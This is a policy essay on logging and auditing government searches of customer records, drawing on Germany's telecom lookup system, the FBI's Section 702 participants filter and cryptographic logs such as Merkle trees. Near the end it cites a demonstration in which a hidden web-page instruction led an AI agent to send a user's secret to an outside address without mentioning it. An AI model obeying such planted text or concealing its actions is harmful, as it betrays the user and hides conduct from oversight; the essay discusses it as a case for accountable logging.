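The closest telecoms precedent is a German system that lets officials look up who holds a phone number. Before activating a number, a provider must record the customer's name, address, date of birth and contract date, even if it has no business need for them. It must also check the identity documents of prepaid mobile customers. The provider keeps the recorded details in a file that the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms regulator, can search at any time.

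The rules are in section 173 of Germany's Telecommunications Act, in the version published by the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2021). An officer sends a request to the regulator, whose system searches the providers' files and returns the answer. The request can use an incomplete name or a similar spelling. Providers must set up their systems so that they can't learn what the regulator retrieved, which makes this a working example of a standing interface that hides searches from the company.

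The list of bodies that may use it is long:

- courts, prosecutors and police
- customs investigators, and the authorities that pursue undeclared work
- domestic, military and foreign intelligence services
- emergency call centers
- the financial supervisor and the competition authorities

According to the Bundesnetzagentur's annual report for 2025, 135 government systems are connected to 142 telecoms companies. The government systems received answers to about 35.11 million requests that year, an average of 96,200 a day, within seconds where necessary.

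The requesting body is responsible for the lawfulness of its request, and the regulator checks this only if it has a particular reason to. For each retrieval, the regulator logs the time, the data used for the search, the data retrieved and an identifier for the person who carried it out. It also logs the requesting body, that body's file number and an identifier for the person who made the request. The regulator may use the log only for data protection oversight and must delete the entries after a year.

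This log names a person at each end of the query, and the regulator keeps it, so a police officer who looks up an ex-partner leaves a record outside the police. But it has no field for a reason, a legal basis or an approver. To find out why a search took place, a reviewer has to take the file number to the requesting agency. An officer could enter the number of a real but unrelated case, and the entry would look normal until someone read that file.

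The Federal Constitutional Court has ruled on subscriber data twice. In the first order, from January 2012, it upheld the automated procedure, in which the regulator retrieves data without the provider's knowledge, but objected to parts of the manual procedure, in which officials send requests to the provider. The order, available in English from the research archive GUARDINT, also held that every exchange of data needs two legal bases, one for the agency requesting the data and one for the body providing it. The court compared them to a double door.

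The Federal Constitutional Court's *Subscriber data II* (2020) made the test stricter. Each of the two laws must be proportionate on its own, and together they must tie the use of the data to specific purposes, a threshold such as a specific danger, and the protection of sufficiently weighty interests. The court's press release, *Legal provisions on providing and obtaining information on subscriber data are unconstitutional* (2020), reports that the court struck down the manual procedure and several laws that let federal agencies use it. Lawmakers had until the end of 2021 to replace them, according to *BVerfG* (2020), a note from the police union BDK. Under the new manual procedure, the requester must name the legal provision that permits the request.

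The 2020 order also dealt with dynamic IP addresses, which a provider assigns to customers temporarily. The provider has to examine records of its customers' traffic to find out who used one at a given moment. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required officials to document their grounds for these lookups so that others can follow and check them. A compute customer's name and address resemble the basic phone record, while its usage history is closer to the IP lookup because it reveals what the customer did. On that reasoning, recording a file number might be enough when an official looks up a name, but anyone who opens the usage history should have to write down the grounds.

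Logging alone doesn't seem to limit the number of searches. The German news site Netzpolitik, in its series *Automatisiertes Auskunftsverfahren*, reports that yearly searches rose from about 7 million in 2012 to over 17 million in 2020 and over 35 million in 2025. These totals include searches by emergency call centers and many routine police checks, so the growth doesn't prove misuse. But the log has no field for the reason for a search, so it can't show what is driving the increase.

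| What the log must contain | Article 25 | Section 702 statute, before RISAA | German section 173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person searching | As far as possible | No | Yes |
| Time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search term | No | Yes, for U.S. persons | Yes |
| Data retrieved | No | No | Yes |
| Reason | Must be possible to establish | No | No, only a file number |
| Retention period | Not set | Not set | One year |

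### Free text or a fixed menu

The obvious way to record the reason for a query is to use a short menu for the purpose and a text box for the facts. The menu is quick to use and produces categories that software can count. According to *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, the FBI must produce yearly statistics on why it ran its U.S. person queries, and nobody can compile those reliably from thousands of differently worded sentences. Free text is tedious to write and slow to review, but it captures the facts that the FBI's drop-down list left out.

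The UK copied the EU's logging duty into its own law, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement to log a justification. The government argued that an officer who misuses a database is unlikely to record an honest reason, and it expected the change to save about 1.5 million hours of police time a year.

Requiring officers to type a reason for each search is useful even if some of them lie. A false reason that contains specific facts gives an investigator something to disprove, and the officer who wrote it can't easily claim later to have made a mistake. The time required is a stronger objection. If each of Germany's 35 million searches required thirty seconds of typing, officials would spend about 290,000 hours a year on it. A compute registry would hold far fewer customers than a national phone system and should attract far fewer searches, so typed reasons would probably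 be practical there.

### How long to keep the log and who may read it

Query logs must be kept long enough for the reviews that rely on them. The Justice Department must review every FBI U.S. person query within 180 days, so a one-year retention limit like Germany's would leave enough time for that review. It would be too short for misconduct that takes years to discover. The FBI's improper searches for people arrested at the 2020 protests became public almost three years after the protests, long after the log entries would have been deleted under the German rule.

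The German limit makes sense, though, because Section 173 puts the retrieved data itself into the log. Each entry is another copy of someone's name and address, and the log becomes a database of people officials have taken an interest in. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests a way around this in its guidance on recording deletions. The log should state who erased which record and when, without repeating what the record contained. A compute registry could do the same for searches by logging account numbers instead of payment details. It could then keep entries for five years, the general period for export records, at less risk to customers. The registry would also have to save old versions of its records, or a reviewer couldn't tell what the person searching had seen.

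Even a log without customer details is sensitive, because the search terms reveal who is under investigation. A smuggler who found his company's name in it could move his money and switch providers. Foreign intelligence services are also interested in such lists. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing current and former officials, that Chinese hackers who broke into Google had gained access to a database of US surveillance orders. The hackers could have used it to learn which of China's agents the US had identified.

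Access to the log needs its own limits. Under Article 25, authorities may use logs to check whether processing was lawful, monitor themselves, protect the data and support criminal proceedings, and they must show the logs to the supervisory authority on request. The German rule is narrower and, as worded, would not let a prosecutor use the log against an officer who had abused the system. The EU version seems preferable because a log deters abuse partly through the threat of prosecution. The system should also record every time someone reads the log, because an official who browses colleagues' searches can learn as much as one who searches the registry.

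### Searches run by software

These rules all assume that one person runs one search for one reason, but in a batch search a single reason may have to cover thousands of names. Lawfare's account of the 2018 court proceedings over Section 702 describes a separate procedure for "categorical batch queries", which required an FBI attorney's approval before anyone reviewed the results. A similar problem arises in Germany, where each of the 135 connected systems sends about 710 requests a day on average, and section 173 requires an identifier for the requesting person every time. If a police program looks up every number in a seized phone, the log will contain an officer's identifier beside each one, whether or not the officer considered any of them.

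AI agents go further because they choose the next search themselves. Suppose Alvarez tells an agent to find out who is behind Halvern. The agent looks up the company, its parent and the parent's director, then opens the accounts of six other firms where that person is a director. It could do this in under a minute. Alvarez's written reason covers the first search and perhaps the second. Logging all the searches under Alvarez's name would attribute the agent's choices to Alvarez, but logging only the program's name would leave no one accountable for them. The words "as far as possible" in Article 25 may let an agency record only the program's name.

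A better entry would name the program, its version, and the person responsible for it. It would also include the person's instruction and the earlier search that led to this one, so that a reviewer could follow the chain from Halvern to the six other firms. "Records opened" would need two fields, one for what the software read and one for what a person saw. If an agent scans 500 accounts and reports one, Alvarez sees only that one, but the agency's software may still hold all 500.

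The written reason becomes less useful when software writes it, because a language model can produce a fluent and specific justification for almost any search. Each automated reason should cite a document that existed before the search, such as the filing of March 4, and the system should check that the document exists and mentions the company. The approver could also limit the search in advance, for example to Halvern's owners, usage for February and at most ten accounts. The system would enforce those limits, and the agent would have to ask a person before exceeding them.

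## Searches that were never logged or counted

A log contains only the actions that an agency's software treats as queries. Programmers use the agency's definition of a query to decide which buttons make the software ask for a reason and create a log entry. If they leave a button out, auditors never see what users do with it. One of the FBI's main systems for FISA data had such a button for about ten years.

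### The FBI's participants filter

The FBI's "participants filter" dates from 2014. An agent could pick an FBI case number or a target's account from a menu and see the target's messages. The filter also listed the people who had been in contact with the target and, at least in the menu version, how often each appeared. The agent could then select one of them and read that person's messages.

Suppose a foreign target exchanged 6,000 messages with 80 people, including 40 messages with an American professor. If an agent typed the professor's email address into the main search box in mid-2024, the rules required a written reason and approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the system recorded the search. If the agent instead clicked on the professor in the filter's list, the same 40 messages came up, but the agent didn't have to enter a reason or get approval, and the system did not record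 the click as a query.

Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division, which reviews FBI searches, noticed the filter during a field office review in August 2024, four months after RISAA became law. The FISC ordered the government to determine whether using it counted as a query. In February 2025 the division reported that it did, and had the FBI turn it off. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff, the FBI then rebuilt the filter so that each use counts as a query and brings up the usual prompts. The division approved the new version, and the FBI turned it back on later in 2025.

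The public account comes mainly from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated March 18. The opinion explains that when a user selected a participant, the software ran a new search of the raw data with the participant's account as the search term, rather than just sorting earlier results. The court still approved the year's procedures and found that the FBI "seems to be improving" in how it applied the query standard. When the government released the opinion that September, the announcement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) highlighted this improvement and did not mention the filter.

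Nobody can now count the searches that agents ran through the old filter. The National Security Division told the court that it had no historical data to judge whether those searches complied with the rules. It thought that most, though not necessarily all, would have met the basic query standard if the agent's original search did. Its investigation found no clear sign of improper searches of Americans, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the records that would have revealed them mostly did not exist.

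The official totals are therefore too low by an unknown amount. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* makes this point about the totals for 2024 and 2025, because the FBI switched the filter off after the 2025 reporting year had begun. Earlier totals must have the same gap, because the filter had been running since 2014. Some of the increase in 2025 may come from the rebuilt filter, whose uses the FBI now counts. The published compliance rates likewise cover only searches the FBI recorded.

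### Mislabeled searches and automatic alerts

The March 2025 opinion also describes searches that the log recorded but the statistics missed. In December 2024 the government reported 2,275 FBI U.S. person queries for the previous quarter. It also reported 56 cases in which staff had wrongly recorded that a search term did not belong to a U.S. person, and 261 cases of the opposite error. Staff had deliberately applied 113 of those 261 labels while testing the system. The court concluded that the FBI still needed to keep more accurate records.

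The FBI also had standing alerts, which checked data against a rule and marked matching items without anyone typing a search. The court noted that these alerts "potentially involved queries". One alert marked messages as empty to help staff manage their work, but it could also mark emails that had information in their headers. The deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed and keep it past its deadline. The FBI turned this alert off in October 2024, but could not determine how much data it had kept too long because its records did not distinguish automatic marks from those made by people.

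A related problem arose at the NSA, where a system let analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers the agency was already tracking under Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection outside FISA. Nobody confirmed that each search met the Section 702 standard. The government argued that NSA policy made the two standards match in practice, and that suspending the automated searches would significantly degrade the agency's work. The court did not think the evidence fully supported the first claim and asked for more evidence. A log entry would not have solved this problem, because there were no facts about the particular search for the software to enter in the "reason" field.

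### The secret opinion of March 17, 2026

A year later the FISC found new problems. The court's opinion was still secret when EPIC sued for its release on November 24, 2026, so the public has to rely on senators and the press for information about it.

The senators' statements are alarming but general. Wyden (2026) told colleagues in an April 13 letter that the court had found "major compliance problems" directly related to Americans' constitutional rights, and that the administration had not fixed them. In a June 3 letter, Wyden (2026) referred to "serious abuses" and directed senators to a classified letter for the details, but neither passage mentions filters.

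Senator Alex Padilla stated in a written question to Todd Blanche, now Attorney General, that the Justice Department was appealing the parts of the ruling that limit its filtering tools, according to VPNLab's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. Some of what senators say may come from the press. Wyden cited news reports when he raised the appeal in a Senate speech on April 16, printed as *FISA* (2026).

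The press has given the fullest description. The New York Times reported on April 9 that the court had objected to filter tools used by agencies with access to the raw data. Its source was unclassified talking points the administration had sent to members of Congress. According to The American Prospect, which relays the report, the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools to follow the rules for searches about Americans. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), citing the Times and the Washington Post, makes the broader claim that the FBI used another filter similar to the one it had switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

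These accounts do not establish how the tools work, how many searches agencies ran with them, or whether anyone used them to look up people without good reason. It is also unclear whether the FBI's rebuilt participants filter is one of the tools the court objected to. "Serious abuses" could mean that analysts spied on people for personal or political reasons, or that the software skipped required steps during ordinary investigations.

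If the press accounts are right, the 2026 case is in one respect more worrying than the first. In 2024 the Justice Department's reviewers found a tool they had overlooked and had it shut down. In 2026 they seem to have known about the tools and accepted them, and the department is now defending at least some of them on appeal. Better monitoring would not settle that kind of disagreement, because someone has to decide what counts as a query.

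### Did the filter search or only narrow?

FISA defines a query, roughly, as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications of or about Americans from the systems that store Section 702 data. Just Security argues that the participants filter plainly fits this definition, because it let agents use a term associated with an American to find that person's messages. The Brennan Center concludes that the FBI systematically violated RISAA by failing to count these searches, record reasons for them, get approval for them or submit them for audit.

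The oversight board's staff agree that the searches were queries and that agents probably skipped required steps, but they think the risk to privacy was minimal. Except in rare cases, the filter returned only messages that the agent's first search had already found. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, takes a similar view in *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He describes the filter as a dropdown menu for narrowing queries and says that using it was not originally seen as a separate query. He adds that the FBI now records and restricts its use as though it were several separate queries.

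The two sides mostly agree on what the software did but disagree on what counts as a query. The Brennan Center's argument holds if a query is any act that singles out a person's information. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that Congress should define the term this way, so that it covers the information "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". Anyone arguing that the filter needed no new approval would have to define a query as an act that brings up records the user could not already see.

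The Justice Department's test was more technical and depended on whether the software went back to the raw data. This is a poor rule for a new registry because programmers could build a filter that loads all 6,000 messages at once and then hides the ones that don't involve the professor. The agent would click on the same name and read the same 40 messages, but the department might classify the click as sorting.

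The staff's argument is reasonable as an estimate of how much extra material agents saw. If an agent already had approval to search for the professor, narrowing the results to one conversation would do little further harm. But an agent could start the filter from a foreign target, and a search for a foreigner does not need the approval that RISAA requires for a search about an American. The agent could then move from the foreigner to the professor without anyone checking the reason for looking at the professor. The agent could have found the 40 messages by reading all 6,000, but few people would do that without a strong reason.

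The broad definition also has a drawback. An analyst may narrow a list dozens of times in an afternoon, and a lawyer who had to approve each step would soon stop reading the requests carefully. It makes sense to log all such acts but require new approval only for some.

### Exported copies and administrator accounts

Even a good definition fails if people can reach the records without using the search screen. An analyst might save 300 customer records to a spreadsheet for a legitimate case. The registry would log one export, but the analyst could then search the spreadsheet for a friend's competitor every day without adding another entry. A colleague who received the file by email would not appear in the log.

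Disputes over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in January 2025, show how this can happen. Members of the team gained access to Treasury payment systems and Social Security databases, and states, unions and other groups sued. In the Treasury case, *New York v. Trump*, officials said in sworn declarations that one team member had been given permission by mistake to change a payment database as well as read it. They found no sign that he had used it. But a forensic review found that he had emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet with names and payment amounts to two officials at another agency without the required approval.

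In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court in the unions' lawsuit, disclosing that DOGE team members had shared data in March 2025 through an outside company's server that the Social Security Administration had not approved for this purpose. The agency could not determine exactly what data they had put on the server or whether it was still there. In the Treasury case, by contrast, investigators could recover the email and its attachment. The difference suggests that an agency needs to control where exported files go, since a log of database searches won't show what happens to those files later.

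Administrator accounts create a different gap. The search screen usually writes the query log, but a database administrator can often read the underlying tables directly or restore a backup on another machine. Agencies need these accounts to repair the system. The March 2025 opinion describes a coding error in a November 2020 update that stopped an FBI system from deleting certain emails and chats. The system kept about 72.4 million items too long, and FBI staff opened 130,514 items after their deletion dates. The FBI deleted the items that nobody had reviewed and kept the rest. It limited access to technical staff, who needed the items to trace reports that contained the information.

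A compute registry could give administrators access for a single repair, under a named account, and have the database itself record which tables they open. Administrators could do most of their testing on invented customer records. The registry could also restrict exports to storage that logs each time someone opens or searches a file.

### A definition for compute customer records

These cases suggest defining a query as any act by an official, or by software running on an official's behalf, that selects, opens or copies customer records in the registry or any copy of it, or that obtains an answer drawn from those records.

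The table compares it with FISA's wording, adapted to compute customers:

| Act | Query under FISA's wording? | Query under the proposed definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a company by name | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting a list on the screen by country | No | No |
| Setting an alert for large customers with a parent in Macau | Probably | Yes, at setup and at each match |
| Downloading the whole registry | Not if the user enters no search term | Yes, for every record copied |
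| Asking an AI assistant who may be hiding a foreign parent | Depends on how the assistant finds the answer | Yes |

The system should log a name search even if it finds nothing. The user still learns that the company isn't in the registry, which a competitor might pay to know.

Suppose an analyst has a list of 300 customers on the screen, and one of them is in Macau. Sorting by country may put that customer at the top, but the log already shows that the analyst received all 300 names, and opening the customer's record would create a new entry. Filtering the list to show only Macau is different because it selects records. The reason and approval for the original list could normally cover the filter, but the analyst should need new approval if the filter singles out a specially protected customer, such as a news organization, or if the analyst opens more detailed data than the original approval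 covered. A rule like this would have caught the move from the foreign target to the American professor.

An official who sets a standing alert should give a reason and an end date, and the system should mark each match as automatic. Published statistics should count alerts and matches, not every comparison the software makes. If the software checked 5,000 customers once a day, it would make about 1.8 million comparisons a year, and counting them would obscure how many searches people chose to run.

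Defining a query by its search terms works worst for bulk downloads, because the definition can miss the act that exposes the most records. If the agency counted a download as one query, it could also reduce its published total by downloading the registry once and searching the copy. The log should therefore include the number of records downloaded and their destination, and the agency should also count searches of the copy as queries.

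An official who questions an AI assistant may type no company name, but the assistant could run forty searches and answer with two names. Each of those searches is a query, and so is the question itself. The case is harder if the agency has already loaded the whole registry into the assistant, which can then answer without searching the database again. Under the proposed definition, the question is still a query because the answer is drawn from customer records. If the official then types "tell me more about the second one", that is a new query about a particular company, much like an agent's click on a name in the FBI's filter.

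## Making a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

An official who looks up a friend's competitor leaves an entry in the query log, but an administrator with access to the log's files could delete that entry or change the name in it. Agencies usually deal with this risk by limiting who can write to the log. Cryptography adds protection by letting anyone who holds a short fingerprint of an earlier version of the log detect changes to it, though it doesn't prevent them.

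### Hashes and hash chains

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

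An agency could hash its whole log every night and send the result to an inspector. But by the next night the log has new entries, so the hash would change even if nobody had cheated. A hash chain avoids this problem by giving each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint after entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. In the example below, Brandt looks up a friend's competitor, Corvane, and an administrator later changes the name in the log to Delmar. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

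| Entry | Search | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alvarez searches for Halvern | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Brandt searches for Corvane, later changed to Delmar | a90b | 3f52 |
| 3 | Chen searches for Norvik | 58d4 | e617 |
| 4 | Alvarez searches for Tessaly | c2f7 | 0b9a |

The second fingerprint changes because its entry changed. The third fingerprint is calculated partly from the second, so it changes too, even though nobody touched the third entry. The fourth changes for the same reason.

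The administrator can recalculate and save all three in a fraction of a second, and the altered chain will then look consistent. The change can be detected only if someone else has kept the original c2f7. Keeping an outside copy doesn't require a public blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording public participation in AI governance, describes a signed log that an organization keeps itself, with fingerprints periodically deposited with an outside service.

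Nobody outside the agency can detect changes to entries added since it last deposited a fingerprint. With a deposit every midnight, Brandt and a cooperating administrator have up to a day to remove the search. Hourly deposits would shorten that to an hour and require only 768 bytes of fingerprints a day.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. An inspector who holds the latest fingerprint and wants to confirm one search from January needs every later entry to redo the calculation. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes this much faster by combining hashes in pairs. For eight entries it looks like this:

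```
                root
              /      \
          t              u
        /   \          /   \
      p       q      r       s
     / \     / \    / \     / \
    a   b   c   d  e   f   g   h
    1   2   3   4  5   6   7   8
```

The letters a to h are the hashes of the eight entries. Hashing a and b together gives p, hashing p and q together gives t, and hashing t and u together gives the root, which depends on all eight entries.

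Suppose an inspector has the root and wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The agency sends the entry and three hashes: d, p and u. The inspector hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q to get t, and combines t with u. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the agency presented it. This is an inclusion proof, and the inspector doesn't have to read the other seven entries.

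A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the inspector received a root, the hash of t and r, when the log had six entries. The agency later sends t, r and s. The inspector combines t with r and checks the result against the old root. The inspector then combines r with s to get u, combines t with u, and checks that result against the new root. If someone had altered entry 2 in the meantime, t would be different, and no set of hashes would pass both checks.

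These proofs stay short because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 21 hashes. For a log of a year of Germany's subscriber searches, about 35 million, an inclusion proof would need at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

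To comply with rules like Germany's, which require deletion after a year, the agency can delete the text of an old entry and keep its hash, so that later proofs still work. If the hash covered only the text, someone who suspects that Halvern is under investigation could hash likely entries and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

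### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind. A browser verifies that it has reached a bank's real website by checking a certificate that links the bank's name to its encryption key and is signed by an organization called a certificate authority. There are hundreds of top-level authorities, and a dishonest or careless one can issue a certificate that lets an impostor pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency publishes certificates in these logs so that the bank can find the false one.

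The authority submits each new certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually 24 hours. The major browsers require at least two such promises before they accept a certificate. Monitoring services read the new entries and alert the bank to any certificate in its name. The logs helped expose false certificates from Symantec, once a large certificate authority.

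*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the tree and both kinds of proof, and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Version 2.0 is still experimental, and Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, knows of no implementation that has adopted it. Browsers use version 1, which also relies on Merkle trees.

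Browsers refuse certificates that have not been logged, and a compute customer registry could similarly withhold search results until the log has accepted the query. *Prezta* (2026), a design for controlling access to industrial equipment, suggests that users supply an inclusion proof with each access request. The registry should also require a proof, not just a promise to log the query within 24 hours, because an official could read and copy a customer's file long before the deadline.

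In Certificate Transparency, a log's operator can show different versions of the log to different readers, a weakness that matters even more for government logs. An agency could show a court one version and its inspector general another that omits three embarrassing searches. Each version would grow normally and pass every consistency proof, so the two readers would notice only if they compared roots. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues advise treating each log as a trusted third party.

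Comparing roots isn't always enough either. Treitz built a formal model of the system and checked it with an automated prover. If the monitors and logs are honest, the system identifies the authority responsible for a false certificate. If only the monitors are honest, a corrupt log can hide the certificate. Exchanging roots doesn't fully solve this problem, because an operator might leave an entry out of every version, and then all the roots would agree.

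Chrome has a better remedy. Users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates and promises they have received, and Google checks whether the logs contain them. In Treitz's model, this removes the need to trust the log, because the evidence that a certificate exists comes from outside it. A query log needs the same kind of evidence, and a provider's own records can sometimes supply it.

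### Designs for secret government searches

An agency can't publish its query log the way certificate logs are published, because suspects would read it. Cryptographers have proposed several ways to check searches while keeping them secret.

In 2014 the White House planned to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and let the NSA obtain them with approval from the FISC. Edward Felten's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, published by Princeton CITP, introduces a protocol he designed with Joshua Kroll and Dan Boneh for this kind of arrangement. The protocol involves a data source, an investigator and a court. It uses identity-based encryption, in which a name or phone number serves as the key that locks a record and an authority issues the key that unlocks it. The investigator can read only what the court has authorized, and an audit log records every action,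 mostly in encrypted form. The protocol can also hide the suspect's name from the company that holds the data.

Goldwasser and Park's 2017 paper *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* addresses a harder case, where the rules are secret. The FISC's unpublished opinion of March 2026 on filter tools is an example. Their scheme uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could prove that its recorded actions are consistent with a secret ruling, although the public still could not judge whether the ruling was sensible. Goldwasser and Park say the scheme could run on the Ethereum blockchain, and a weaker version on Bitcoin.

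The most developed proposal for US courts is *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018). It deals with court orders for customer data, which judges often seal and then forget to unseal. When a judge signs an order, the court posts to a public ledger the date the seal expires and a commitment, which is a hash of the order and a random number. The commitment reveals nothing until the court publishes both the order and the number, and the court can't swap the order in the meantime.

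The agency then posts a commitment to its demand, with a zero-knowledge proof that the demand matches the order. The public can verify that the demand and the order name the same email address without learning the address. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If linking a demand to one order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the demand matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders. Each proof is 287 bytes. Proofs took a few seconds to a couple of minutes to generate, and a few milliseconds to about a third of a second to check.

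The system also lets judges produce joint statistics without revealing their own figures. A judge who issued 7 orders could split that number into 52, −61 and 16 and send each part to a different server. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all the judges, and the servers' totals add up to the number of orders nationwide. No server learns how many orders any judge issued. Frankle and colleagues used twelve servers, one for each of twelve regional appeals courts, and computed a total for 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds. When every judge took part in the whole calculation instead, computing a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes.

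These times come from invented data on a single 16-core computer, so they leave out the delays of a real court network. Questions such as how many judges issued more than ten orders took much longer, up to tens of minutes. That is still fast enough for statistics published once or twice a year. Cloud providers could use the same method to publish the total number of government demands without revealing how many each company received.

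Customers have no role in that design, but *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which they do. Its main example is British police access to communications data, such as records of who called whom. Officials post each request to an append-only log, encrypted so that only the auditor and the person concerned can read it. People find the entries about themselves with a key calculated from the identifiers that the agency and the provider use for them. The auditor also publishes a scrambled version of the data, from which anyone can recompute the official statistics. In tests on a million invented records, the error was under 2 percent for combinations that occurred in about 11 percent of the records.

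Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The two prototypes handled 40 and 102 requests a second, while British authorities made about 750,000 requests a year, or about one every nine seconds during working hours. Germany's automated system averages just over one request a second.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because suspects could look themselves up too. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that can identify a user on request, offers a partial solution. After a delay, the public learns which identifications officials requested, why, and whether they succeeded, but never the user's identity. A compute registry could publish its queries the same way and notify the customer separately once the case closes.

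British officials could approve urgent requests orally and complete the paperwork later, so Hicks and colleagues concluded that blocking every invalid request was not enough. A registry that refuses unlogged searches would need to accept a short entry marked urgent and require the full reason within a day or so.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to AI services. It describes a system that processes users' prompts inside protected hardware, which the provider can't look into. Data can leave only after the software has recorded its exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read. In one demonstration, a hidden instruction on a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent didn't mention this in its answer, but the user could see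 it in the log. Logging added 0.44 percent to the time the agent needed for a set of test tasks.

The system also guards against split versions of the log. Before sending any data, the user's software checks which log the service writes to, and it later accepts records only from that log. This requires users to trust the hardware makers and whoever reviewed the code. A less demanding approach logs the rules for using the data instead of each use. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), users' devices require proof that the data access policy is in a public log. That kind of log would not record a query by an official who had a bad motive but broke no software rule.

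No government appears to use any of these designs for its own searches. Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose criticism of sealed orders inspired the 2018 system, told MIT CSAIL (2018) that he hoped court administrators would adopt it once it moved beyond a proof of concept. Eight years later, *WarrInt*, by Ukani, Greer and colleagues, calls both that system and the one from 2014 "blue sky" designs. It reports that court staff still print and scan orders, and add case numbers and stamps after the judge has signed, which would invalidate an ordinary digital signature. Each of the 94 federal districts also adopts technology at its own pace. A new compute registry could avoid most of these obstacles because its searches would run entirely in software, but subpoenas to cloud providers would still face them.

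### Comparing the agency's log with the provider's

Double logging is a simpler way to get the outside evidence. The agency and the provider each record every retrieval, and a third party, such as an inspector general's office, compares the two logs. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for audits of private files. An AI auditor queries a company's files through a narrow interface, a hash chain covers the messages between the two sides, and the company's software keeps its own record.

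Suppose a provider's log for March shows 1,000 retrievals and the agency's shows 988. The reviewer should match individual entries by request number, since the totals can mislead. If only 980 entries match, the provider has 20 that the agency lacks and the agency has 8 that the provider lacks. Those 8 need an explanation too, because the provider may have handed over data without logging it. In the simpler case, all 988 match and 12 are missing from the agency's log, which could have several causes:

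| Possible cause | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The provider logged the searches just before midnight on March 31, and the agency just after | The agency's log for April |
| One demand covered 13 accounts, which the agency logged once and the provider 13 times | Whether the entries share a request number |
| The provider's software logged repeated attempts after a lost connection | Whether the provider sent the data more than once |
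| Officials got oral approval in an emergency and haven't done the paperwork | The case file and the approver's account |
| Someone outside the agency used a forged order or a stolen account | Where the provider sent the data |
| An official avoided the agency's log, or an administrator deleted entries | The fingerprints that the agency deposited elsewhere |

Criminals can forge government demands for customer records. According to Ukani and colleagues, Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker in September 2023 after receiving a fake search warrant, and the FBI reported in 2024 that criminals were sending forged demands from hijacked government accounts. An agency that checks only its own log will not find these demands, because its staff did not make them.

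The deposited fingerprints help distinguish deleted entries from searches that were never logged. If the agency deposits a fingerprint every hour and someone deletes an entry the next day, the agency can't produce a valid consistency proof for the later log. If all the proofs pass, either the agency's system never recorded the 12 searches or someone removed them before the next deposit.

The reviewer could compare the agency's records with the provider's without seeing every customer's name. The agency and the provider would each combine every request number and account with a secret number that only the two of them know, hash the result and give the reviewer the hashes. The reviewer would ask for names only where the hashes don't match.

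Of the three routes to a compute customer record, a demand served on the provider suits this method best, because the provider has to act on each one. A standing interface allows it only if the provider's machines keep some record of each search. Germany's system prevents providers from learning what the regulator retrieved, but an interface that hides searches in this way could still leave the provider an encrypted receipt that only the reviewer can open. The provider would then learn how many searches were made but not whom they concerned. A similar wiretapping design by Adam Bates and others, which Frankle and colleagues summarize, encrypts copies of the intercepted data so that only courts and other auditors can open them, and keeps logs that auditors can compare with police records.

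When an agency searches records it already holds, the provider isn't involved and so can't keep a second log. The nearest substitute is to have a separate body run the registry, as Germany's telecoms regulator does for phone numbers, and to compare that body's log with the investigators' case files. Two logs kept by the same department would offer much weaker protection.

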